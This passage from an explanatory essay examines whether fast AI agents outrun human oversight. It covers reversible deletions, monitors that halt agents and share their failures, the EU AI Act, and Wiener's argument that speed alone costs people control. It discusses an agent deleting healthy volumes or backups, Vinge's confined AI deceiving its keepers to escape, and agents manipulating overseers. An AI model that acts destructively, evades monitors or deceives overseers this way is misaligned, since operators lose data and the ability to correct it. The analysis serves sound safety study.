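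One of Danielsson and Uthemann's own arguments also counts against fixed triggers. They argue that every crisis is different, and that the data needed to recognise one arrives too late. An indicator chosen after the last crisis may therefore show nothing unusual in the next. They expect central banks to need a second kind of facility, in which an AI system simulates possible interventions and carries out the best one, either automatically or under human supervision. In a crisis lasting minutes, the supervising official would be in much the same position as the storage engineer.

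### Making actions reversible

Making an action reversible lengthens the window for response without slowing the process. Suppose that deleting a volume only takes it out of service, and the storage system keeps the data for another 24 hours. The agent still finishes at second 125. When the engineer understands the mistake at minute 15, she can still restore all 40 volumes. Her total response time of 930 seconds is about a ninetieth of the new window.

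The company pays for one extra day of storage, and customers can't use the healthy volumes until she restores them. This is still a much better result than any other remedy in the table achieves, and it doesn't depend on her responding quickly. Ghanem ranks reversibility first because it makes errors recoverable, though at some expense.

A holding period postpones the effect of an action, whereas a restorable deletion takes effect at once. A bank may hold an unusual payment for an hour so that the customer can cancel it, but the recipient has to wait. Holding periods suit actions that people can rarely take back, such as sending money or publishing a document.

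The period has to cover the slowest likely response. If the agent deletes the volumes on a Friday evening and nobody reads the alert until Monday, 24 hours is too short and the company loses the data. In one of Yan's cases, a user discovered a corrupted file only days later, when the backups were corrupted too. An organisation that checks its data once a month therefore needs backups that go back more than a month.

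The process must also be unable to destroy the copies. PocketOS's backups were no protection, because its agent could erase them too. Keeping the copies in a separate system that the agent cannot access would avoid this. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in essential services such as power and water, recommends combining ways to roll back changes with narrow permissions, isolation and human approval.

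Undoing an action becomes harder as other people and machines respond to it. An engineer can easily restore a deleted volume if nothing else has happened, but if another program has already notified customers that their data is gone, the engineer can't unsend that notice. Knight Capital's trades were final because each had another party, who may have resold the shares within seconds. Keeping data also causes problems besides the expense of storage, especially when a customer has a legal right to have it erased.

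Some actions, such as a missile strike or the release of a secret, are irreversible however the system is designed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people control such a decision only if they can prevent or constrain it before its consequences become irreversible. For these actions, the user has to rely on approval, limits, or another machine.

### Giving the fast response to another machine

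Designers of nuclear plants assume that the operators will be late. When they analyse an accident, they don't count on any operator action in the first minutes, commonly the first 30, so automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe for that long. The rule costs money, because the plant needs more pumps, valves and sensors than it would if a person could step in at once, but it gives the operators that time to work out what has happened.

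Under the 30-minute rule, automatic equipment can make up for operators who do nothing for that long. The rule does not stop operators from acting sooner, though, and early action can be worse than none if they switch the equipment off. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling started automatically about two minutes into the accident, and the operators then cut it back.

In 1999, the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki analysed who should decide whether to abort a take-off. Every take-off has a decision speed, V1, above which the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the runway. The closer the aircraft is to V1 when an engine fails, the less time the pilot has to decide. For example, if the aircraft gains 4 knots a second and the engine fails 8 knots below V1, she has to begin stopping within two seconds. Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to take over in the most urgent situations, though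 a pilot who has rehearsed this moment should be faster.

Inagaki compared the expected results of human and automatic control, and concluded that the automation should decide when the person can't respond effectively within the window, and that otherwise the person should. As an invented example, suppose the automation chooses correctly 95 percent of the time and the pilot 99 percent, but any choice she makes too late fails. She should then decide only if she is in time on more than about 96 percent of occasions, because below that the automation gets better results.

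On this analysis, neither the person nor the machine has to hold authority permanently. It can pass from the person to the machine as the time left to respond shrinks. But something has to estimate how much time is left, and in an emergency the machine usually does this. A false engine warning just below V1 could make it abort a take-off that a pilot would have continued safely.

Companies can use the same approach with AI agents by having a second program monitor the first. The simplest monitor for the storage agent counts deletions and halts the agent after the third, at about second 15, which saves 37 volumes. The monitor doesn't interpret fault signals, so it can't repeat the agent's misreading, but it also halts every justified run of more than three volumes. If losing a healthy volume costs $10,000 and halting a justified run costs $5,000, as assumed earlier, an automatic halt saves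 money when more than one run in 75 is a mistake.

A more sophisticated monitor uses a language model to judge whether each action is dangerous, as Anthropic's automatic check does. It can let most justified runs through, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Ghanem describes this with a formula from research on software reliability. Let b be the chance that the agent makes an error in a given situation, and t the chance that the monitor misses it. Over all situations,

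rate of undetected errors = average b × average t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when the agent and the monitor tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose the agent errs in one run in 20, and the monitor misses one in ten errors from other sources. If the two fail independently, one run in 200 contains an undetected error. But if they are built on the same model, the monitor might miss half of this agent's errors, which would raise the rate to one in 40. Ghanem calls the ratio between these two rates, here 5, the coincident-failure ratio, and recommends measuring it with known faults instead of assuming that a different supplier guarantees independence. Researchers have found such shared errors among language models, though nobody has measured them across all the roles that Ghanem considers.

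The user may also learn of the monitor's errors late. If it halts a justified run at night, she may discover in the morning that broken volumes stayed in service for hours. If it misses a dangerous action, she gets no alert and sees no sign that anything went wrong. FirstEnergy's operators likewise got no alert when their alarm software stalled.

A monitor can send a regular signal while it is running, with an alarm that goes off if the signal stops. This would reveal a crash within minutes, but not a monitor that runs normally and makes bad decisions. To detect bad decisions, someone has to test the monitor with known faults and check a sample of what it let through. So although an automated monitor protects the volumes in the seconds when no person could, people then have a second machine to supervise over the following weeks.

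### Speeding up the user

Even if the company halved all three of the engineer's times, she would stop the agent at second 465 and still lose every volume.

The user can limit the damage much more if she stops the agent before investigating. Suppose the company has trained her to do this, and the alarm goes off after the third deletion, at second 15. If she takes 20 seconds to decide and 30 to act, the agent stops at second 65 with 20 volumes gone. When the right response to an alarm is always the same, a person mainly adds delay, so the company could connect this alarm directly to the stop command and lose only three volumes.

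People are more useful when the right response depends on the situation, and in those cases the quality of the alert matters. Listing the affected volumes, the agent's reason for deleting them and the fault signal could take minutes off the investigation. If alerts are triggered too easily, people stop reading them promptly, which slows the response in the long run.

Someone also has to be available to respond. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. An engineer on call at home costs less, but she may have to wake up and find her computer before she can respond.

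People decide and act faster after rehearsal, as drivers taking over from automated cars did. Similarly, participants in the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group reported some initial uncertainty about the March 2020 trading halts, because exchanges handled orders differently during a halt, but said that experiencing the first halt had reduced it. American exchanges already had to join at least two tests of the halts a year. The group recommended that designated trading firms join at least one, and confirm that they could receive the halt messages and send orders afterwards.

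Drills also show whether speeding up the user can work. Ghanem suggests recording how long people take to halt a system during drills, and Thapa and colleagues make the time from detection to containment one of their five criteria for judging whether AI is safe enough for essential services. If the storage company timed its engineer at 930 seconds and its agent at 125, it would know before any accident that it needed another remedy. People who expect a drill tend to respond faster than people who are asleep, so companies should treat the results as a best case.

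### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Companies that make these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

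- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that looks after an ordinary company's storage would probably not count as high-risk in either category.

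Article 14 doesn't specify how soon information has to reach the person in charge, so an inspector has no deadline to check. The storage company could give its engineer a working stop button, good training and complete records, and she would still press the button at second 930, when the deletion was already final. A court might decide that such oversight is not effective, since the article requires people to be able to detect and address anomalies, and she could no longer address this one. That ruling would depend on how the court interpreted the word "effectively".

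Definitions of human control often include time. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) adopt a description of meaningful control as the capacity to make informed choices within adequate timeframes. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene "while intervention can still alter the outcome". They consider a stop unproven until someone has used or tested it. They also want AI companies to publish, voluntarily at least at first, how long they take to build their systems and how long they take to check them.

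Lawmakers can set deadlines. The EU's 2017 rules for algorithmic trading require a firm's monitoring system to produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, and require the firm to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. These rules cover the first part of detection and the final action, but they don't limit how long staff may take to notice the alert or work out what it means. Knight Capital's emails were also prompt, but nobody acted on them in time.

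## The argument that speed alone costs people control

Deadlines for alerts, such as the EU's five-second rule, help only if the person who receives the alert can still change the outcome. If she usually can't, people could lose control of important matters just by being slow, however obedient their machines are. Wiener believed that slowness could cancel out people's control even over a machine no more intelligent than they are. The full argument has four premises:

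1. Some processes act on information before their users can have it.
2. To prevent a harm, a person has to know of it and act within the response window.
3. If the window closes first, her power to intervene is empty.
4. Competition extends such processes to matters of high stakes.

The conclusion is that people can lose control of high-stakes matters even if no process disobeys them or is more intelligent than they are.

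The storage engineer's case fits the first three premises, because her stop command is useless by the time she has a reason to use it. The fourth premise extends the problem from one company's data to power grids, banks and weapons.

At most, the premises establish that people can lose control in this way. They don't establish how often this happens or how much control people lose. To show that an engineer who is too late to stop one run has lost control of a whole task or domain, one would have to rule out every other way of controlling that task or domain.

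### Samuel's reply to Wiener

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a checkers program that learned to play better than he did, replied to Wiener in *Science* later in 1960. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes him as writing that a machine has no will and does not work by magic, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", the belief Wiener had set out to refute.

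Samuel's reply addresses the fear that machines might develop a will of their own, but not the argument about time. Knight Capital's servers had no will and ran code the firm's own programmers wrote, but its staff could not stop them in time.

Samuel's claim is more useful against the second premise. If a machine's makers determine everything it does, they can build in limits before they switch it on. But to do that, they have to know what they have put in. Knight, for example, had stopped using Power Peg nine years before new code accidentally restarted it.

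Samuel kept to his view, calling the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962). In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he commented on one of Wiener's early papers, accusing Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judging his fears largely unjustified. Two decades without a catastrophe count against those fears as a forecast for that period. But if the fourth premise is right, the danger grows as people entrust more to fast machines, and Samuel noted in the same comments that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined still did not fully exist.

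### What users know and machines don't

People sometimes learn things before their machines do, as the vaccine wholesaler's sales manager did when she heard that a clinic was closing. Users also know best what they want, and that can change overnight. Someone might therefore object to the first premise by arguing that users know the most important facts before their processes do.

But learning one fact first does not make up for learning another late. The sales manager's news gave her a reason to stop the ordering agent's next purchase, but no more time to do it.

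Speed also has limited benefits for machines. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers an agent that is sped up while its surroundings are not. It can think more between observations, but it learns less about the world per unit of thinking, so its decisions become less informed. The cold store's controller would gain almost nothing by checking its thermometer a million times a second, because the air doesn't warm that fast. But it would still be about seven and a half minutes ahead of the night manager, which is all the first premise requires.

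Hutter adds that sufficiently intelligent outsiders could record a very fast virtual world and replay it in slow motion to see what was going on. Similarly, the engineer can use an agent's logs to follow every step at her own pace, but by then the 125 seconds in which she could have acted have passed.

### Control that people set up in advance

The second premise is false as it stands, because a person can prevent a harm she never hears about if she has prepared for it. A limit on deletions, or a second machine that monitors the agent, protects the storage company even if the engineer sleeps through the incident. Similarly, someone who sets a thermostat controls a room's temperature without intervening.

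If no earlier arrangement covers a harm, a person still has to know of it and act within the window to prevent it. With the premise narrowed in this way, the argument applies only to harms for which people prepared badly or not at all. These can still be grave, as in the Iberian blackout, where engineers had built the automatic defences for a different kind of failure.

The objection also depends on what counts as control. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gives five requirements for control in his 2025 essay *Control Inversion*. People must be able to understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. In a fast incident, people respond too late to do the last two. The engineer can still change the agent's goals and boundaries between runs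 to keep the same accident from happening twice, but this helps little if the first accident ruins the company.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of rapid AI progress, argues that some protections are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Its examples include agreements to share power and reforms of slow-moving institutions. An engineer can write a limit for a storage agent in minutes. Governments may need years to negotiate an agreement, so they can be too late to prepare, just as the engineer is too late to intervene.

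### Harms that take time

The third premise is almost true by definition, since nobody can prevent a harm that is already complete. It applies to machines as well as people. A reader commenting on *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates*, which describes experiments with the strategy game StarCraft, pointed out that an agent can't influence events that happen too fast for its sequence of actions.

Critics can still dispute how often the chance to intervene passes before people can act when the stakes are highest. Many grave harms require someone to build something or to get consent from institutions that act slowly, and faster computation does not necessarily shorten either process.

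Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, develops this objection in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He is responding to the fear that a superintelligent AI could gain overwhelming power within days or weeks by inventing new technology. He argues that an inventor has to test ideas against reality, and that a test takes as long for a brilliant experimenter as for a mediocre one. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

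Luuk supports the argument with a simulation in which an agent tries to improve its abilities by testing ideas, some of which become available only after it has confirmed others. In the four most relevant settings, the agent starts with a tenth of the relevant knowledge, and there are nine useless ideas for every real one. The agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best idea available instead of picking at random. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones, however intelligent the agent is. In two of the settings, ten steps also require authorisation, adding a further delay. Luuk ran each combination of setting and intelligence level 100 times and measured how long the agent took to make every improvement it could.

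A simple formula limits how much intelligence can help. Let H be the intelligence of the better agent, L that of the worse one, and r the share of available ideas that would currently lead to an improvement. If every test takes equally long, the better agent finds its next improvement faster by a factor of

(H + (1 − H) × r) / (L + (1 − L) × r).

Luuk gives his superintelligent agent an intelligence of 0.9 and his regular one 0.1. If one idea in ten is productive, the superintelligent agent is 4.8 times as fast. It has no advantage if every idea is productive, and as productive ideas become rarer, its advantage approaches but never exceeds a factor of nine, the ratio of the two intelligence levels.

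The table shows how many times faster the superintelligent agent finished than an agent that chooses almost entirely at random.

| Setting | Without authorisation | With authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 77.2 | 18.0 |
| Physical | 82.4 | 42.8 |

Authorisation narrows the gap because both agents have to wait for it. Suppose one agent needs 10 hours for a job and another needs 100. If approvals add 20 hours to each, the faster agent's advantage falls from 10 times to 4 times. Physical testing slowed every agent but did not narrow the gap. Even an agent that always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time in the physical setting without authorisation, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

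That last result mostly restates an assumption, because Luuk made each physical test take 100 times as long. The authorisation result is also limited. The simulation treats authorisation only as a delay, with no reviewer who might refuse a request or approve it by reflex, so the result shows that waiting slows a capable agent, not that people would use the wait to catch anything. In Anthropic's experiment, testers had as much time as they wanted and still approved most of the dangerous commands. Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration of his framework, not a model of real AI systems, and it leaves out competitive races.

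Luuk's argument is strongest for technology that nobody has built yet. Existing physical systems can fail very quickly, as the Iberian grid did within 79 seconds. He allows for this with a scenario he calls a "disaster waiting to happen", in which dangerous equipment already exists and only a thin layer of authorisation protects it. People can also respond too late to a slow harm, as Wiener's bottle factory shows.

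Luuk also concedes that his safeguards may fail in purely digital systems, where an agent can get past them and act before anyone responds. His examples are financial transfers at machine speed and changes to cloud systems by an agent with the right credentials. The storage agent's deletions belong in the same group. For such systems, he proposes to "put physics in the loop" by requiring physical keys or several people's approval for critical actions, which would deliberately lengthen the response window. He adds that if an AI system improves itself very quickly, its operators won't be able to reduce its intelligence fast enough, so they have to contain it in advance.

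The third premise therefore matters most for digital systems and fast machinery that already exists, and much less for harms that require new laboratories or factories, or the agreement of several independent institutions.

### Does competition force people to delegate?

The first three premises become much more worrying if people have to put fast processes in charge of important matters. Nuclear weapons are the clearest historical example of rivals shortening their own response windows. According to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), an American president who sent bombers had two or three hours before they reached the point of no return. With intercontinental missiles, he had only a few minutes to decide, and nobody could recall a missile after launch.

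Rivals can feel this pressure even when they are not behind. Hong reports that in 1960 almost half of Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in nuclear capabilities. The supposed missile gap did not exist, but President Kennedy still added 220 missiles and doubled the capacity to produce more. The example only partly supports the fourth premise, because a person still had to order any launch.

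Companies may hand over decisions more gradually. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a hypothetical company whose AI has spent a year producing successful advertisements from detailed human descriptions. The company may find it more efficient to ask the AI for another campaign based on past successes. People then take part in fewer advertising decisions, even though nobody decided to give up control.

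Leaders of AI companies say they face similar pressure. In a joint statement reproduced in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, they warned that AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories, who included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, wrote that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They have an interest in presenting their pace as forced on them, but they also wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", which would be pointless if nobody could slow down.

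The main objection to the fourth premise is that people choose to delegate, and rules can change what they choose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegating decisions is not in itself a loss of control, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A storage company that can switch to another agent next week is in a much better position than one whose staff have forgotten how to manage the servers.

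Aguirre also thinks governments can stop the race. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes legal caps on the computation that companies use to train and run AI, partly to prevent AI from "operating too quickly". Security features in the chips would help enforce the caps. He considers this feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was far more pessimistic. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He argued that competition would also favour the more dangerous machines, because built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than unrestricted ones.

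Whether a rule works depends largely on whether it also binds rivals. A trading firm that pauses alone may lose money to firms that keep trading, but a stock exchange can halt them all at once. No authority has that power over governments. Governments can sign treaties, as they did on nuclear testing in 1963 and on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, but each has to trust or verify the others. They can also reduce the reward for speed. Hong describes how American analysts wanted each side to have enough weapons to strike back after an attack, so that neither would gain by attacking first. A government that can count on being able to strike back has less reason to launch within minutes.

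The fourth premise is therefore more plausible for rival states than for firms under a common regulator. It barely applies to the storage company, because no competitor would gain anything if the company's agent waited 17 minutes before finishing a justified run.

### Vinge's prisoner

In a thought experiment about confining an AI, Vinge also asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He argued that over some years of their own time, the readers could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

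At that ratio, one second for the keepers is nearly 12 days for the prisoner. The prisoner can plan for five years while a little over two and a half minutes pass for the keepers. If they then spend a minute considering the prisoner's advice, the prisoner has almost two more years to prepare answers to whatever they might ask.

To escape, the prisoner must also want to leave, which assumes a conflict of goals, and be intelligent enough to deceive the keepers. Vinge calls a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman" and doubts that speed alone would always be enough. He asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

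The keepers also have to act on the advice, and they are safe while they do nothing. The prisoner can think for ten thousand years, but the door stays locked until one of them opens it. The storage engineer's agent doesn't need anyone's permission, so she loses volumes every second she does nothing. Speed alone is therefore much more dangerous when a process can act without permission than when it has to wait for it.

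Keepers who ignored all advice would be safe but would get nothing from their prisoner. They presumably built the prison to get advice, and rivals who follow their own prisoner's advice may get ahead of them. So Vinge's example depends on competition as well as speed.

### Aguirre's slow chief executive

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences one day for every 50 that pass at her company. As Clark (2025) retells it in *Import AI 435*, weeks of work go by while she sleeps. The company finds well-meaning ways to work around her and tries to transfer as much autonomy as possible to itself, so that it no longer has to wait for an executive who is slow and often absent.

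An eight-hour night for the executive lasts 400 hours for her staff, or ten 40-hour working weeks. If she takes five minutes to answer an email, they wait just over four hours. An hour-long meeting with her takes up more than a working week of their time. This 50-to-1 ratio is not extreme for current AI, since GPT-5.6 Sol in its fastest mode writes 142 times as fast as an average adult reads.

How much control she loses depends on how long each matter takes.

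| What happens in the company | Company time | Time she experiences |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis that lasts a day | 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| A crisis that lasts a week | 7 days | 3.4 hours |
| An annual plan | 365 days | 7.3 days |

A crisis that lasts one company day may end before she finishes reading about it. But she can still set annual plans by writing a new one each week. If her managers send her a 200-word report every company day, she receives 50 reports, or 10,000 words, in each of her own days, and can read them in 42 minutes. She would depend on what the managers chose to include, as ordinary chief executives already do. Speed alone prevents her from managing the company day to day, but not necessarily from setting its direction.

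Speed alone doesn't fully explain why the company tries to bypass her. Her staff could stay loyal and wait for her answers, at great expense. They have a reason not to wait if a rival company doesn't, or if they care more about results than about whether she remains in charge. Neither motive is hostile to her, but the second is a mild conflict of goals, because she wants to keep her authority and they see it as an obstacle. Aguirre himself uses the story to illustrate diverging goals and the limited amount of information she can take in, as well as the difference in speed.

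She could also protect her authority in advance by requiring her signature for large payments and changes to the company's rules. The staff then couldn't legitimately bypass her on those matters, but a decision she considered for one hour would hold them up for 50. She would have to reserve few enough matters that the company could bear the delay.

### Which conclusions need more than speed

The two thought experiments and the original argument support conclusions of very different strength.

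| Conclusion | What it needs besides speed |
|---|---|
| A person can't stop a particular action in time | Nothing |
| A person loses everything at stake in one incident | No limit, copy or monitor that covers it |
| The chief executive stops making day-to-day decisions | Staff who act without waiting for her |
| The company takes over her authority | Competition, or staff who want to decide for themselves |
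| Vinge's prisoner escapes | A wish to leave, enough intelligence, and keepers who act on the advice |
| A process defeats limits that would hold against mere speed | Conflicting goals and enough ability to find a way round them |
| People permanently lose control of a domain | No realistic way to replace the process or change the rules |

Some accounts of how people might lose control to AI rely on the stronger assumptions without always separating them from speed. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* expects the agents that win the competition to be deceptive, seek power, and manipulate their overseers into giving them more freedom. If that is right, the danger is much greater than the one in the numbered argument, but it no longer comes from speed alone. Sienicki and Sienicki make weaker assumptions, arguing that even fairly limited AI systems can be hard to control if people deploy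 enough of them or connect them to important decisions. They also insist that each step from an initial failure to a permanent loss of control needs its own evidence.

A loss of control need not lead to harm either. If a fast process shares its users' goals and makes no serious mistakes, they may never regret being unable to stop it. Aguirre, whom Clark quotes, thinks that even then people could not meaningfully control a superintelligence, because of the gap in "speed, complexity, and depth of thought". Of these, only speed is a matter of timing. If the chief executive's staff were merely fast, she could understand any decision she took the time to examine, and change the policy behind it before the next annual plan.
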